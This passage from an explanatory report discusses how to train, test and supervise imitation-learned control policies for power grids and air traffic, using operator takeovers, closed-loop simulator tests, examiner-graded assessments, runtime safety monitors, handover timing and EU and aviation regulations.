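If the operator is paying attention only half of the time, they catch 45% of the bad steps, and 1.1% of the unchallenged steps are bad. The risk that a step is bad is then less than half lower when the operator stays silent. A method that labels all unchallenged steps "good enough" would include these bad steps, which would tend to be the subtle ones. One could count silence as approval only when there is evidence of attention, for example when the operator had the relevant display open or had just acknowledged an alarm on that line.

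Operators get less practice as the model handles more of the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Skills deteriorate when people don't use them, yet operators may need more skill than usual when they take over from an automatic system, because something has gone wrong. Suppose ten dispatchers carry out 300 corrective actions a month, or 30 each. If the model handles 98% of these, six a month remain, less than one per dispatcher, and they will be the hardest cases. The model would then learn its emergency responses from people who hardly ever act, and the quality of those responses would probably fall over the years.

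### Practising in simulators and starting with advice

A training simulator overcomes several of these objections. The policy can make mistakes there without harming anyone, which makes even DAgger possible. Instructors could load states in which the policy has failed and have crews take over, which would give operators practice and the model new data. However, the crews would know that a failure was coming, so they would probably take over earlier than on a quiet night shift. That helps the training data but makes supervision look more effective than it is.

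Simulator time is limited too. If training a model required 2,200 takeovers, as many as in the motorway experiment, and each took 20 minutes, it would take more than 700 hours. That is over a third of the yearly running time that Hall and colleagues cite for nuclear training simulators, and crews already need those simulators for their own training. Nobody has measured how many takeovers a grid policy would need, and the number might be lower or much higher.

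The other reply is to start with a model that only proposes actions, which the operator carries out. The operator then has no need to take over, and explicitly accepts or rejects each proposal instead of staying silent. When the operator rejects a proposal and does something else, the record contains both actions for the same state, the kind of pair PPL trains on. Operators also keep making decisions, which should preserve more of their skill than watching the model act.

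Acceptance is also an imperfect signal, because a tired operator may approve any proposal that looks reasonable. In a random sample of cases, the software could hide the model's proposal until the operator has chosen an action. Comparing these cases with the rest would show how much the proposals influence operators, and operators would get practice in deciding alone.

Advisory mode can't show the states that the policy would have reached by itself, because the operator stops each bad action before it has consequences. A simulator can fill part of this gap. It could start from each state in which an operator rejected a proposal, carry out the proposal, let the policy continue, and later hand control to the operator. These sessions would focus scarce expert time on mistakes the policy actually makes.

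## How can one tell whether a copied policy is ready for an emergency?

The easiest measure of a copied policy to compute is *open-loop accuracy*, the share of recorded states in which the policy's action matches the operator's. It is worth tracking because a sudden drop can reveal a broken data feed or mislabelled records. But it should not be the final test of how far to rely on the policy, because a policy that would cause a blackout can still score well.

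A copied policy can match most of an operator's recorded actions and still fail in an emergency. Suppose a line overloads in the first of six recorded five-minute steps, and the dispatcher immediately disconnects some customers. The line then stays within its limit for the other five steps, and the dispatcher does nothing more. A model that never acts would match the dispatcher in five of the six steps, or 83%. But the line recovered only because the dispatcher acted. With the model in control, the line would have stayed overloaded and tripped after about 15 minutes.

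A *closed-loop test* exposes this failure, because the model's own actions determine the states it faces next. The test needs a simulator, since running it on a live grid would be too risky. A model that passes can then run alongside the operators without showing them its output or acting on the grid, and later give advice that they can reject.

### Testing each kind of emergency separately

A closed-loop test starts the simulator shortly before a fault and leaves the policy in control for at least an hour afterwards, which is long enough to see whether the policy's remedy causes trouble later. The score should depend on what happened to the plant, such as whether the lines stayed within their limits and how many customers lost power, regardless of whether the policy agreed with the dispatcher.

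The company should also run the same scenarios with no action, with an optimiser and with human crews. If the optimiser can't save the grid either, the policy's failure may have been unavoidable. If most crews succeed where the policy fails, the company has a good reason not to use it in that kind of emergency.

A test should report results separately for each kind of emergency. Suppose it contains 900 failures of a single line, 80 failures of two lines and 20 voltage surges. A policy that survives 891 of the single-line failures, 72 of the two-line failures and none of the voltage surges still has an overall success rate of 96.3%.

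The kinds of emergency to test can come from written procedures, past incidents, near misses and combinations of faults. Within each kind, the tests should vary the demand, the equipment already out of service, and which measurements arrive late or wrong. It also helps to leave a few kinds out of training. If a policy handles double line failures without having trained on them, that is some evidence that it can cope with other new combinations of faults.

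Training and test data should be split by event, not by time step. Neighbouring snapshots of one emergency are nearly identical, so if they are divided between the two sets, the policy can pass the test by memorising the event.

### How many clean runs are enough

Let p be the probability that the policy fails in one kind of emergency. If the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this probability is 5%:

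(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, so the runs rule out only failure rates above that. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 clean runs.

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often emergencies occur. If one occurred in every 10,000 five-minute decisions, there would be about ten a year, and roughly one failed response a decade.

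The bound covers only the kinds of emergency in the test. If the 300 runs are spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind has 30 runs and a bound of about 10%. For 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold at once, each must rise to about 16%. The runs must also be independent, and 300 replays of one stormy afternoon with slightly different demand are much closer to one test than to 300.

A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the developers need to test the policy on new scenarios to calculate a new bound, because they have adjusted the policy to the original 300.

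### An exam for trainee controllers, adapted for machines

A pass mark is harder to define in air traffic control than on a grid, because a controller can work dangerously and still keep every aircraft apart. For *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) therefore had the people who examine trainee controllers assess two AI agents. The work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

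New NATS trainees take a five-month Basic course, which follows objectives set by UK law. Practical exercises test 39 of these objectives. Over a year, the researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which objectives should apply to a machine. They kept most of those on safety, controlling and planning, but only some of those on coordination, which means handing aircraft to neighbouring sectors as agreed. They left out communication and human factors, so the agents sent their instructions through software instead of speaking on the radio.

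The agents' developers could use about 30 practice exercises. The assessment consisted of three 30-minute exercises, which NATS also keeps hidden from human trainees. An instructor watched each run, graded every competency on a four-level scale and wrote down the reasons. A certified assessor then read the reports together and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass, but there is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error rarely fails a candidate, while a repeated flaw in technique may.

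Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials, while Falcon uses an optimiser to adjust each aircraft's waypoints and flight levels. Neither agent learned by imitation, so the results don't measure how a cloned policy would perform, but the exam would work equally well for testing such a policy.

The table shows in which competencies the assessor found each agent satisfactory.

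| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor noted no loss of separation by either. The course requires controllers to *ensure* separation, so that aircraft stay apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another whose path it will cross. An agent might clear it for the full climb because, at current speeds, it should pass well behind the other. But if it climbs slowly or the wind changes, the two could meet. The safe instruction is to climb to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and stay there until they have passed. The assessor noted that Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and gave one unsafe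 clearance.

An automatic score that counted only losses of separation would have passed both agents on safety, which is the best argument for human examiners. Grid tests have a similar gap if they count only overloads and ignore the N-1 rule.

The written reports also helped the developers improve Hawk. In January, Hawk let several aircraft reach the edge of the sector at the wrong level, and its plans seemed short-term. The developers changed its rules to give exit levels more priority and detect conflicts earlier, and by August the assessor was satisfied with both.

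Carvell and colleagues checked how much the result depends on who is judging. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is clearly better than chance but only moderate, so it makes sense to have an assessor weigh several reports. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

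The researchers also checked the simulator by replaying the instructions from 46 trainee sessions. On average, the simulated aircraft were within 0.3 nautical miles and 40 feet of the tracks from the college's own simulators. Instructors judged that errors below 2.5 miles and 500 feet were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict, and between 92% and 100% of aircraft in each exercise stayed within those limits. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports a similar check on the practice exercises. A grid company could replay its dispatchers' recorded actions and compare the simulated flows with the measured ones, although agreement on routine days wouldn't prove that the simulator is right during a cascading failure.

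Three exercises are so few that even a perfect result in three independent tests would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, though detailed reports from an expert contain much more information than three passes would. Hawk's second assessment is also less independent than its first, since its developers had read the January reports and the same three exercises were apparently used both times. The objectives cover conflicts between crossing, converging and overtaking aircraft, but not emergencies such as engine failure. Human trainees who pass the Basic course still need a good deal more training before they control real traffic.

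### Silent running, then advice

In silent running, also called a shadow trial, the model receives live data and chooses actions that nobody carries out or sees. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), Project Bluebird aims to run the world's first live shadow trial of an airspace sector. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* states that using such agents in live operations would take substantial further validation and regulatory work.

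Silent running can reveal practical problems that don't show up in a simulator, such as measurements that arrive late, equipment missing from the model's input, or a stream of needless warnings on windy days. But it is still an open-loop test, because only the operator's actions affect the system. When the model and the operator disagree, engineers have to simulate what would have followed from the model's choice.

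Silent running also can't supply enough emergencies. At about ten a year, collecting 300 would take nearly 30 years. The evidence about emergencies therefore has to come mostly from simulation, and silent running mainly tests whether the model works on the data it would receive in the control room.

In the advisory stage, the operators need testing too. Some simulator sessions should include proposals that instructors know are wrong, to measure how often crews reject them. Suppose that in one kind of emergency 5% of the model's proposals are bad, and crews reject 90% of the bad ones. If the two kinds of error are independent, crews will accept a bad action in 0.5% of cases.

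A cloned policy's mistakes and the operators' failures to catch them probably aren't independent. The policy learned from these operators or their colleagues, so it will tend to make the mistakes that they make themselves and are least likely to notice. If the crews all trained on the same faulty procedure, they might approve nearly every bad proposal that follows it. The deliberate errors in the test should therefore include actions that look familiar and are wrong only in that particular emergency.

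### Detecting trouble while the policy is running

No set of tests covers every emergency, so a policy that acts by itself also needs a *runtime monitor*, a separate program that checks for states the policy can't handle. Some monitors detect unfamiliar states by measuring how far the current state is from those in the training data. Others estimate whether the policy is heading for a failure. Both kinds are useful because a state's familiarity doesn't reliably indicate whether it is safe.

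Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, combine the two for a robot arm that learned by imitation. At each step, their monitor calculates a safety score h from three things: whether the camera can see the target object, how closely the image resembles those in the demonstrations, and how well the gripper lines up for a grasp. A network sets the weight of each according to the stage of the task. (The gripper unavoidably hides the object during a grasp, so poor visibility matters less then.)

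A good score now doesn't help if the next movements ruin the grasp, so a second network estimates the lowest score that the policy will reach from this point on:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = min( h(sₜ, aₜ), γ · Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) )

Here γ is a discount factor close to 1. On a power grid, h could be 1 minus the highest line loading. If the loading is 0.90 now and would reach 0.96 and then 1.04 under the policy, h is 0.10, 0.04 and then −0.04. With γ = 1, Q is already −0.04, although no line is overloaded yet.

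When Q is zero or more, the robot carries out the policy's action unchanged. When Q is negative, the monitor adjusts the action in small steps that raise Q, stopping when Q is no longer negative or after ten steps. To train the second network, Ahmed and Begum ran the policy about 500 times per task in a simulated copy of the workspace, with displaced objects and added noise. About 40% of these runs failed, and the monitor learned from them which situations are dangerous.

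The tests involved picking out a particular sweet and placing an object in a bowl, with the objects moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees.

| Task | Runs per condition | Success, policy alone | Success, with TAIL-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a sweet, simulated | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Placing an object, simulated | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Picking a sweet, real robot | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
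| Placing an object, real robot | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

Two of the figures for the policy alone can't be exact, since 23.3% of 200 runs and 25.0% of 50 runs are not whole numbers, but the improvement is far too large for this to matter. The perfect scores deserve more caution because, by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6% after 50 runs without a failure, or 1.5% after 200.

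Ahmed and Begum also tested the common method of training several networks and treating disagreement between them as a warning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, disagreement between five networks scored 0.525, while TAIL-Safe scored 0.999. When the policy failed, the networks tended to produce the same wrong action.

Another comparison shows that a monitor can detect danger without being able to correct the action that leads to it. One that learned to classify states as safe or unsafe scored 0.987 for detection, but its attempts at correction succeeded only 6.9% of the time. This was because its safety output was nearly flat in the unsafe region and gave no direction to move in.

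TAIL-Safe is a promising design, but its predictions become unreliable when objects are further out of place than in the simulated training runs, which matters a great deal for emergencies. The simulation also slightly overestimated success, predicting it for 8% of the real robot's failed grasps. A grid monitor trained on simulated line failures could likewise give a reassuring score during a voltage surge if nobody had simulated one. TAIL-Safe's method of correction wouldn't work for substation switching, because there are no small steps between configurations. A grid monitor would have to search a list of actions or call the operator.

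False alarms could also be a problem. TAIL-Safe wrongly flagged 1.58% of safe states. At the same rate, a grid monitor that checks every five minutes would raise four or five false alarms a day. If one step in 10,000 were a real emergency, there would be about 160 false alarms for each emergency. Requiring several warnings in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real emergency.

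### Handing over in time

TAIL-Safe detected failures an average of 410 milliseconds before they happened. That is enough time for an automatic correction, but a person would hardly have noticed the alarm. A monitor that can only alert the operator has to do so much earlier.

The warning is early enough only if

time left for an effective action ≥ time to understand the situation + time to act

A policy that returns control to the operator late violates this condition most seriously. By then it has probably applied the usual remedies, some of which may have made matters worse, and the operator has to take over at the hardest moment of the emergency with the least time to act.

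Suppose an overloaded line will trip after 15 minutes and disconnecting customers takes two minutes. The nuclear crews in Jung's study needed between 320 and 625 seconds on average to identify an event. If a dispatcher needs as long to understand what has happened, the policy must hand over somewhere between the third and the eighth minute. A policy that keeps trying for ten minutes is too late in either case. (Diagnosing a reactor fault is a different task, so these times are only a rough guide. Many crews were also slower than the average, and a safe limit has to allow for them.)

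A copied policy should probably hand control to the operator based on the time left to act, not on its own confidence. On a power grid, a simulator can estimate when the last effective action will stop working, and the system can call the operator well before then, even if the policy still has actions to try. If the warning comes late, the system could first take an action that gives the operator more time, such as slightly reducing a generator's output. The operator should also see immediately what the policy has already done, which actions remain and how many minutes are left.

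Testers should count a late handover as a failure of the system, even if the policy made no errors afterwards. They can have the policy hand over at unannounced moments while a simulator crew is busy with other work, and record how often the crew still prevents the accident. Crews who rarely act by themselves will probably do worse as they lose practice, so the test should be repeated from time to time even after a good result.

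### What the rules require

Few official texts on these questions are binding yet. The most important binding one is the EU's AI Act. It classes as high-risk, among others, AI systems intended as *safety components* in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but that list does not include chemical plants.

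*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrows what counts as a safety component. Its purpose must be to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or its failure must endanger them. According to the regulation's explanatory part, a system meant solely for user assistance or performance optimisation has no safety function.

A policy that carries out emergency actions on a grid by itself would very likely count as high-risk. The status of a policy that only advises is less clear, because the draft examples on the European Commission's page *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile. The page lists a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown as high-risk, but its examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that warns the control centre of an impending outage and one that detects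 anomalies for an operator to check.

The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains that the guidelines these examples illustrate are not binding. The final version is due by the end of 2026. Under the draft, an electricity company's system counts only if a member state has designated the company as a critical entity. The consultation closed four days before the new definition took effect, so the final examples may well differ.

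For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's intended purpose. It sets no minimum number of examples, but a company would struggle to defend an archive with only two emergencies if the intended purpose includes handling them. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against overreliance, overriding their output and stopping them safely. An operator who gets control 30 seconds before a line trips has little effective oversight, even with the formal power to override.

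These duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure systems described above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It isn't obvious whether retraining a policy on new takeovers would count as a significant change. If it does, a policy that keeps learning from operators could lose its exemption when it is retrained.

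The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that one such standard, on quality management, had appeared that month and that the rest were still in development.

The Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to aviation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead take them into account when it writes new aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would apply them to each area of aviation. Neither proposal is binding unless it becomes a rule.

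EASA's existing guidance centres on *learning assurance*, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as EASA's counterpart to the development assurance used for traditional software. Developers must define the model's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which it has to work as expected. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this definition must also guide how they select, collect and prepare the training data.

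That approach suits copied policies well. If the domain includes a radio failure during a storm, the developers have to show that their data cover one. If it doesn't, a monitor can check for that condition before the policy acts. The current guidance covers AI that assists or cooperates with people. A new issue, which EASA (2026) still described as a proposal in September, would extend it to reinforcement learning and to more autonomous systems.

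Guidance for industrial control systems is voluntary too. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. (Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment.) It advises companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to design AI systems that can fail without disrupting critical operations.

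In 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend judging an AI system by how much autonomy it has and how serious the consequences of its failure would be. The document creates no new legal duties, but a plant that wanted a learned policy to act on the reactor would still have to justify it under the existing nuclear rules.
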